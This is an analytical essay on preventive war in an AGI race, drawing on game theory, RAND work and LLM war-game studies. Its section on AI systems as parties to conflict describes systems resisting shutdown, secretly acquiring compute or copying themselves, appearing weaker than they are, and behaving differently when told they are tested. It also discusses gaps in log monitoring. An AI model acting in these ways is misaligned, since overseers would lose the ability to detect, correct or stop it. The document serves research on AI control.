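Uncertainty about AGI could make leaders more or less willing to attack. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, it might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or near the danger is.

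These opposite effects may come from uncertainty about different things. A government that doubts whether AGI would change the balance of power has a reason to wait, as in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, while one that is convinced of AGI's power but cannot tell how close its rival is to building it has a reason to hurry. As evidence of AGI's power accumulates, governments will doubt that power less, but they may still not know how close their rivals are.

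*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) offers competing views of what would make the AGI race safer. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, so a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

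Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency. A faster race that stayed secret would shorten the period of doubt, but it would also give rivals less time to discover what was happening.

### Can AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

In the same collection, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let one country conquer another that has nuclear weapons. To make that possible, AGI would have to help its owner destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons before launch, or stop them all from reaching their targets.

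To destroy an entire nuclear arsenal, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles and hit them at almost the same time. It could not test the whole operation in advance. Even if it had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one survived.

Even a perfect missile defence might not stop a nuclear attack, because a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities or send them into ports on undersea vehicles. It could also deploy decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose among plans by tossing a coin in private. No AI system, however intelligent, can predict the coin toss without the necessary information.

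Fearon also doubts that explosive economic growth would give a state much power over a nuclear rival. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which size and strength largely decide the winner. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

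Fearon expects AGI to have military uses. Better targeting, for instance, could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But people would still have to build new weapons and train forces to use them, which would give others time to respond. If Fearon is right, the gain from secretly developing AGI may be smaller than the cost of attacking a nuclear power to prevent it. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the deterrer would then not attack, even if it had no chance of detecting the project.

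Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain, but it doesn't show how an attacker would get around the obstacles Fearon describes. Several of those obstacles, such as the lack of any realistic test, don't depend only on the attacker's intelligence.

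Secrecy may also make the two sides respond differently to doubts about an AI system. The state that has the system may not trust it to find every enemy weapon, but its rival knows even less and cannot be sure it would fail. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon likewise considers mutual fear during a crisis a more likely danger than a planned first strike.

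### Would leaders believe it in time?

A decisive advantage would not provoke an attack if rivals did not foresee it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. The researchers consider an attack more likely if a rival's leading AI systems are clearly improving themselves very quickly.

A state's AI capability may never be very clear to outsiders. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments cannot count AI as they count aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore judge the balance of power differently, and each could expect to win a war. A secret cyberattack might add to the confusion if one side entered a crisis without knowing that the other had compromised its systems.

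Delaney expects China to follow American AI development closely, because China has strong intelligence services and American companies probably cannot keep their work secret from them. China's beliefs about American progress should therefore be fairly accurate. But Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's approach, based on large language models, will lead to superintelligence. People with these doubts could know what an American company was doing and still see no reason to attack.

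Government exercises at RAND offer slight evidence of how officials might reason. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants' advice on responding to an "AGI" depended on how much time they thought the US government had. Those who saw a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. If those procedures include checks on the evidence, bypassing them could make a mistaken attack more likely. But an exercise cannot show whether real leaders would take the same risks.

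Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, emphasises that leaders decide whether to attack based on what they believe about AGI, even if they are wrong. He advises a state that is ahead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, although AI companies have reason to do so to attract investment. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because leaders who understand how powerful AI might become could prepare for it but might also be more willing to attack. A government that says it is racing to gain a decisive advantage may also make its rivals more willing to attack, which is the trap that Katzke and Futerman describe.

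### Major wars and smaller attacks

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But they think leaders might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as American leaders did in the Cuban missile crisis. An AI race could also make an existing dispute more dangerous. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a crisis over the island might be more likely to lead to war if both powers also feared losing the race.

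Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because the harm they would do is obvious. Cyberattacks, sabotage and other limited actions may look safer, especially to an attacker that expects to remain unidentified and so has less reason to fear retaliation.

Defences may not deter such attacks either. Mueller notes that even a small chance of success can justify an attack if the attacker loses little by trying. Suppose a government is sure that its rival is arming and expects to lose 0.4 if the rival's project succeeds. If the government loses 0.001 by attempting sabotage, and failure has no other consequences, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above 0.25 per cent.

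Mueller groups the ways to discourage an attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. These can conflict. A state cannot both secure its data centres as fully as possible and leave them vulnerable to reassure others. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion while making the rival more capable of attacking. Mueller therefore particularly values measures without these drawbacks, such as better ways to identify attackers. Many measures that help an AI industry recover from attack also pose little threat to others, although they may be expensive.

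Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity if AGI requires very large computing clusters. Frelinger and Mueller would prioritise avoiding disaster over winning or slowing the race.

China may also have little wish to attack. Mueller suggests it might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal what they learn and put the technology to better use. Its leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

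Mueller attributes major wars largely to capable leaders who make poor decisions despite having fairly good information. If he is right, better detection of AI projects would prevent fewer wars than Debs and Monteiro's model implies.

### Games of racing and sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AI race as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. Root finds that mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

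In an example with invented payoffs, each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other sabotages.

Root then adds powerful "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. Another version adds accumulating risks to both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. These shared risks can create conditions for cooperation to limit the spread of AGI.

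In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. This differs from hidden investment because Root's summary of the games includes no secret project that one side might detect before it matures. In the first game, evidence of the rival's choice would make no difference, because sabotage is always the better response. Evidence does matter in Debs and Monteiro's game, where the deterrer wants to attack only a target that is arming. Root's first game can explain why two rivals might sabotage each other even when each can see what the other is doing, but not why a state that wants to spare an innocent rival might attack one by mistake.

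*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) leaves attacks out of its basic game. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one develops AGI, and the other benefits from adopting it later. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

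Both countries in this game have the same information and the same beliefs about AGI's benefits and risks. This assumption makes the incentives to race easy to see, but it rules out cases where one country thinks AGI would be decisive and the other thinks the danger is imaginary.

### The problem of verification

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, are pessimistic about a conventional arms-control treaty for AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it is important to both the military and civilian sectors, and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A government can disguise military work as civilian work. A search thorough enough to find it could expose military weaknesses, as weapons inspections can, and also industrial secrets.

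Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Members might require special hardware, watermarks or safety procedures for military systems. Companies might join for benefits such as access to valuable markets and government help with compliance costs.

Such a cartel could make weapons easier to recognise, but it would reveal less about the research that led to them. A covert project would also have no reason to mark its systems. Vaynman and Volpe are less worried about a sudden advantage because they assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time. They also expect the size and duration of any lead to be uncertain, which would give the leading state less reason to exploit it. The assumption of nearly simultaneous progress might fail if AI-driven research could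 quickly widen a small lead.

Brundage is more hopeful about verification for the most advanced systems. He proposes accounting for how companies and countries use their computing power, so that inspectors can reduce the unexplained share to an acceptable level. The usefulness of such accounts depends partly on how many chips governments could hide.

### Reassuring rivals

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it were about to gain much more powerful AI than theirs. Under a strategy of restraint, it would try to convince them that it would not threaten their survival even if it easily could. This would not necessarily require it to slow its own AI development.

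Complete reassurance may not be necessary to prevent an attack. A rival may doubt that AI can give any state such power, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance of all three is 12.5 per cent. If signals of restraint reduce the chance of the third to 20 per cent, the chance of all three falls to 5 per cent. A rival that expects war to do a tenth as much harm as the loss it fears might attack in the first case but not in the second.

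Patell and Guest identify two main obstacles to reassuring a rival. The power shift problem is that today's penalties may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that a country's aims may change, because new leaders take office or existing leaders become more aggressive as they gain power. A rival that accurately understands a country's intentions today may therefore still not feel reassured about the future.

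They examine four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking the promise brings a penalty | A public pledge | Dominance may be worth more than reputation |
| Sunk cost | The state pays now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI systems follow their rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | The state pays later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | An aggressive state would pay too |
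| Reducible cost | The state pays now and recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds | The cost may be too small to matter |

Sunk costs fail to show that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war. Suppose avoiding the war is worth 10 to a restrained United States, while an aggressive one would gain a further 50 from dominating its rivals later. The aggressive state would then accept any loss that the restrained one would accept to look peaceful. A penalty for breaking a promise of restraint could distinguish the two, but it would have to exceed 50.

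The United States could begin with more modest measures. It could hold regular talks with rivals, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models should follow, and appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and narrow the exceptions that let a president delay or limit notice of covert action. Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough but that several together might be. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for secret AI-derived weapons might lead others to think that such weapons were close.

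A stronger approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to exploit its advantage. For example, the United States could limit itself to building AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities or reliably refuse to use them against other states. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. A permitted system might also invent a weapon that works without AI, or help build a successor without the same restrictions.

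Hidden capability weakens these guarantees further. To believe them, a rival would have to know that every disclosed system was safe and that no undisclosed system existed. Inspectors who examine one model learn nothing about another in a secret data centre. Even a disclosed model may be hard to check if its developer wants to keep its methods secret, and someone with access to the model's weights could cheaply undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

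Patell and Guest also consider placing American chips in a country the United States has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Secret chips would make this less reassuring. If the United States had as many secret chips at home as it had known chips, putting 60 per cent of the known chips abroad would place only 30 per cent of its total computing power at risk.

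The promise might not have to last forever. Patell and Guest note that if a rival expects to catch up, it needs reassurance only until then. But if the leading state hides its progress, the rival cannot tell how far behind it is or how long the promise would have to hold.

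## AI systems as parties to the conflict

An AI system could itself secretly gain strength. It might rent computing power through an account its operator doesn't know about, copy itself to other servers, or alter the training of its successor. Its operator, and any other AI system that feared it, would then be in the deterrer's position. Nobody has confirmed such a conflict, so the evidence consists of theory and games in which language models play the role of states.

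### Why people and AI might fight

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applied the bargaining theory of war to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate an opponent's decisions, and are about as powerful as people. Systems much weaker than people would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain. A single system, many copies of one, or a loose coalition could fight something like a civil war without having its own government.

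Fighting would still harm both sides, so they should be able to reach a deal unless they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other's promises. Goldstein thinks both obstacles would be unusually large.

An AI system's strength is hard to judge. Nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. The fighting might be mostly digital, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and weapons that kill people may do nothing to software. Developers have little insight into how a trained system reaches its decisions. The system may also behave differently outside the conditions it was tested in, and act too fast for people to follow.

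These difficulties matter only if they lead the two sides to different estimates. Goldstein expects them to, because people and AI may analyse evidence differently, each may bluff, and many people may refuse to believe that a machine could be an opponent. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute. People who are certain of victory would want at least 80 per cent of the total, and a system that gives itself a 30 per cent chance would want at least 24 per cent. These demands add up to 104 per cent, so no division would satisfy both.

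The commitment problem arises because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may come to improve themselves. People who expect a system to demand more later may prefer to fight early. As in Powell's model, a sudden jump is more dangerous than gradual growth of the same size.

Some obvious compromises would themselves shift power. Allowing a system to improve itself within limits would make it somewhat stronger, while a system that accepted an off switch would become weaker and less able to hold people to whatever they promised in return.

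A war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but AI systems may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore show restraint only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

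### Hidden aims and hidden acts

Most of this argument does not require secret investment. Doubt about a system's strength or goals concerns its hidden type rather than hidden investment, and Goldstein notes that a shift in power can cause war even when both sides are fully informed. Humans also cause much of the growth in AI capability, since developers buy the chips and choose to train larger models. Humans are the declining side, yet they are paying for their rival's rise, partly because the companies that profit would bear only part of the harm.

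The problem becomes one of hidden action when an AI system itself decides to gain strength and can conceal that it has done so. Tests may show whether a model tends to deceive people, but only a record of its activity can show whether it has left a copy of itself on another server. Patell and Guest study signals of restraint, which concern a state's type rather than its actions. Even if an AI system could believably signal good intentions, people would still not know what it had already done.

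### When people suspect a system

Debs and Monteiro's game can represent hidden action by an AI system. The system first decides whether to gather resources in secret. Its operator then checks the logs, which either reveal the activity or leave it unclear whether there was any. Finally, the operator shuts the system down or lets it run, and if it runs, any secret investment takes effect.

The main difference from war is that the attacker loses less by attacking. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the system would gain 0.4 from the investment and lose 0.05 by making it, and the operator has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. The operator loses only 0.01 in service from a shutdown, so a shutdown is worthwhile once the chance of secret investment reaches 2.5 per cent.

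Among 820 systems in this position, 40 invest, and operators catch and shut down 20 of them. The 800 systems that are not caught, including the other 20 that invest, produce unclear logs. Operators shut down 600 of these, of which 585 did nothing wrong, so about 94 per cent of all shutdowns are mistaken. A mistaken shutdown is much less serious than a mistaken war. If the systems have no interests of their own, it harms only the people who were using them.

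Operators can become even more suspicious when they cannot tell which type of system they have. Suppose 5 per cent of systems would always invest in hidden capability and the rest never would. After an unclear log, the chance that a system is investing is 2.6 per cent, which is just enough to justify shutting it down, so operators would shut down every system with an unclear log.

If an AI system came to run payments or hospitals, the operator's loss from switching it off might rise to 0.5, more than the operator would lose by letting it grow stronger. An operator who foresees this has a reason to switch the system off earlier. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly finds that people halt an AI when its later independence and bargaining power would be greatest. It also considers people who would halt a highly capable system if they knew how capable it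 was. Such a system would have a reason to appear weaker than it is.

The basic model assumes that an innocent target does equally well whether or not the deterrer attacks. That may be wrong for a system that values its continued operation. If a shutdown would cost the system L, secret investment is unprofitable when

(1 − p)E − pL ≤ k.

A system with something to lose is easier to deter, provided it cannot prevent its shutdown. When L is 0.3, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it, compared with 87.5 per cent when L is zero.

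If an AI can resist being shut down, its concern for survival becomes dangerous. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down first, while the AI either cooperates or fights. Conflict is the only equilibrium when the AI expects to do at least as well by fighting as by cooperating. An AI that expects to be shut down soon has less to gain by cooperating, so people's suspicion can cause the conflict they are trying to prevent.

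Resistance does not require conflicting goals. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI that only wants to help a perfectly rational person may avoid shutdown because it knows something the person doesn't. For example, it might know that stopping a repair halfway would leave a power station unsafe. Surprisingly, letting the two communicate can make the AI defer to the person less often.

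### Could the two sides make a deal?

Goldstein suggests measuring capabilities better, slowing their growth and giving AI systems a stake in peace, for example through property and contract rights. A system that can trade and keep what it earns has more to lose from war. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops this idea as a way out of a prisoner's dilemma between people and AI.

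The rights are subject to the same commitment problem. LawAI, a legal research institute, published a commentary on the article which argues that people cannot credibly promise to respect an AI's basic wellbeing, especially as AI capabilities improve. Trade at least gives people a continuing reason to keep their agreements. But its value to an AI system depends on how people behave in the future, and a system that becomes strong enough may no longer need to trade.

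*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* adds that any mechanism for enforcing a deal must bind an AI system that may later become smart enough to get around it. The best time to create such a mechanism is therefore while people still have leverage. But at that stage the AI system has little power to make people keep their promises, and many people may see no reason to bargain with it.

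### Two AI agents that cannot see each other

Suppose two AI agents work for competing companies and each can secretly rent more computing power. Each agent is both target and deterrer. It decides whether to invest, receives an imperfect signal of whether the other has invested, and can then attack before the other's new capacity is ready.

If both invest, neither gains on the other and both have wasted money. They would do better if both held back, but neither can verify that the other has. Suppose, as in the earlier sabotage example, that each would lose 0.4 if its rival's investment matured and 0.05 by launching an attack that always works. Each would then be justified in attacking if it saw a 12.5 per cent chance that the other was investing. Each must also consider that the other is making the same calculation and may strike first.

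Copying makes an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each copy of the rival, and one surviving copy can finish the project. The attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against one copy, 35 per cent against ten and 12 per cent against twenty. At twenty copies, even an agent certain that its rival was investing would no longer attack. Starting from one copy and doubling every hour, the rival would reach twenty in less than five hours. Copying therefore discourages late attacks but encourages early ones, when the evidence is weakest.

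Two agents built on the same model might know each other's type unusually well, since each could run the model to see how it responds to a given situation. But neither would know how many processors the other had rented.

Copies can also exist without anyone noticing them. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies an agent that has located another and must choose whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, without knowing which other agents are nearby. An unseen agent might punish a strike or help an agent that held back.

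In one of Dam's examples, the located agent is known to be hostile and will attack in every later round. If nobody else acts, an agent that strikes can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 of three rounds, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking remains better under every belief about unseen agents only if the chance that one of them acts is at most 44.5 per cent. With two hundred later rounds, the limit falls to 3.9 per cent. Dam proves that when there is an even chance that an unseen agent acts, striking first cannot be justified without further assumptions about unseen agents, unless every other course is known to be fatal. The same limit applies to the arguments for collaborating and for doing neither, so the result gives no general reason for restraint.

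Dam also counts a warning as a weapon if it leads someone else to strike. An AI agent could attack a rival by reporting it to the operator who can switch it off. This might take the agent almost no effort, and the operator would have to work out whether the report was honest.

### The people who own the machines

An obvious objection is that developers own the hardware. They can read a system's logs, cut its network connection and test a copy of it, none of which a government can normally do to a foreign weapons programme. Developers should therefore be much more likely than rival states to detect hidden investment, perhaps likely enough to prevent the problem.

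This is the best reason to expect people to keep control of present systems, but it depends on careful monitoring that detects an investment before it matures. If an investment takes an hour to mature and the operator checks the logs at one fixed time each day, the check falls within that hour in only about 4 per cent of cases. Goldstein warns that people who have to match an AI's speed will also make more mistakes.

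Much of the activity also takes place outside the developer's laboratory. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They found a large gap between tests before release and monitoring afterwards, when a system works with software and staff that were not part of the tests. People who find an AI useful also tend to check it less carefully.

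Bollinger and colleagues list twelve signs of a loss of control. They rate unexpected outside connections or copying as highly informative but hard for outsiders to detect, unless a regulator gives them access to private data. Outsiders can more easily watch traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models, but they can learn less about systems that run entirely on their owner's hardware. Nobody has validated these methods on a confirmed loss of control, because no confirmed case was available.

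AI agents have sometimes exceeded the access their developers meant to give them, so owning an AI system does not guarantee control over it. But these incidents alone do not show that a system was building strength for a later conflict.

Using AI to monitor AI solves the problem of speed, but the monitors may be misaligned too. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models monitors drawn from the same population as the systems they watch. If a fraction z of that population is misaligned, the probability of detection falls from q₀ to q₀(1 − z). Starting from 90 per cent, it drops below the 87.5 per cent needed for peace in the earlier example once about 3 per cent of the population is misaligned. In the paper's model, misaligned systems die out below a tipping point and take over above it.

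### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also had language models play opposing leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), two nuclear powers choose moves at the same time, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduces the choice to attacking or doing nothing. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), models compete to destroy each other's base on a partly hidden map. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead uses multiple-choice questions with no live opponent.

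| Study | Models and runs | What a player could not see | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 models, 21 games | The rival's current move, and whether an escalation was an accident | Tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games |
| Chupilkin | 4 models, 320 games | The rival's current move | An attack in the first round of 51 of the 80 basic games |
| Ricci | 15 models, 54 matches | The rival's uranium, distant buildings and launches | A nuclear launch decided 46 matches |
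| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models, 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers | No live opponent | A nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23% of escalation answers, depending on the model |

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash never made a concession, even when losing. Models launched all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini did so deliberately once, and the other two times a simulated accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. In every game about a shift in power, models argued for acting before the balance changed, which is the preventive motive, but the scenario text included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

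In Chupilkin's basic game, 65 per cent of games ended in war. The share rose to 81 per cent with three players and to 100 per cent when players knew which round would be the last. It fell to 42.5 per cent when players could exchange messages. Across all versions of the game, 96 per cent of GPT-5's games ended in war, while Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic version. Players could not invest or grow stronger, and attacking a peaceful opponent brought the best payoff, so these attacks show little about fear of a rival's future power.

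Ricci's game comes closest to hidden investment. To launch a bomb, a player needed enough uranium, a finished silo and the location of the enemy base, and players could never see each other's uranium. In the 36 matches with the most consistent rules, 78 per cent ended in a nuclear victory. Models mentioned anything nuclear in only 14 per cent of the turns in which they built a silo, but announced tank production in 41 per cent of the relevant turns. Ricci cautions that the models may just have left out an optional message. In one match, DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have the 25 units of uranium needed for a bomb when it had 24. Its opponent, which had 11, believed the threat and accepted a draw.

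No losing side launched a bomb as a precaution, but this isn't good evidence of restraint, since many may have been unable to launch and none had any warning. The game also cannot reveal mistaken preventive attacks, because building a bomb was the usual way to win, so a player had no reason to think its rival might be innocent.

In one set of questions, Jensen and colleagues asked models how strongly a state should intervene against another's nuclear programme. No model chose the most forceful option more than 9 per cent of the time, and the models usually chose a middle course. This is more restrained than the behaviour in the war games, but here the models were advising on a single decision.

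None of the four directly tests the mechanism in Debs and Monteiro's model. As with human players, the missing experiment is a game in which one side can secretly buy future strength. Language models could play it thousands of times at little cost.

### Do present systems have aims to bargain over?

The simulations also support another objection to Goldstein, that present systems may have no stable aims. Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to a model five times and got the same answer in all five runs only 43 per cent of the time. Payne found that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models chose the last move of a scripted crisis against an opponent without nuclear weapons, and some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned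 in Japanese than in English.

Models also answer differently when told that they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) collected 12,800 judgements from 20 models. Adding one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values reduced average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100, and the average fell for every model. A model's behaviour in a simulated crisis is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in a real one.

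Goldstein's argument is about future systems, and companies have a commercial reason to build agents that pursue goals over long periods. An agent could also pursue one goal for long enough to gather resources even if its aims varied between conversations. Unstable aims would make a deal harder, because one copy might not keep a promise made by another.

A system with no aims of its own could still gather computing power because its training rewarded this or because someone instructed it to. If someone instructed it, the bargaining problem is with that person. If training produced the behaviour, there may be nobody to bargain with, and a threat of shutdown works only if the system's behaviour responds to it. Otherwise, the operator would have to rely on finding the activity in time and stopping it.
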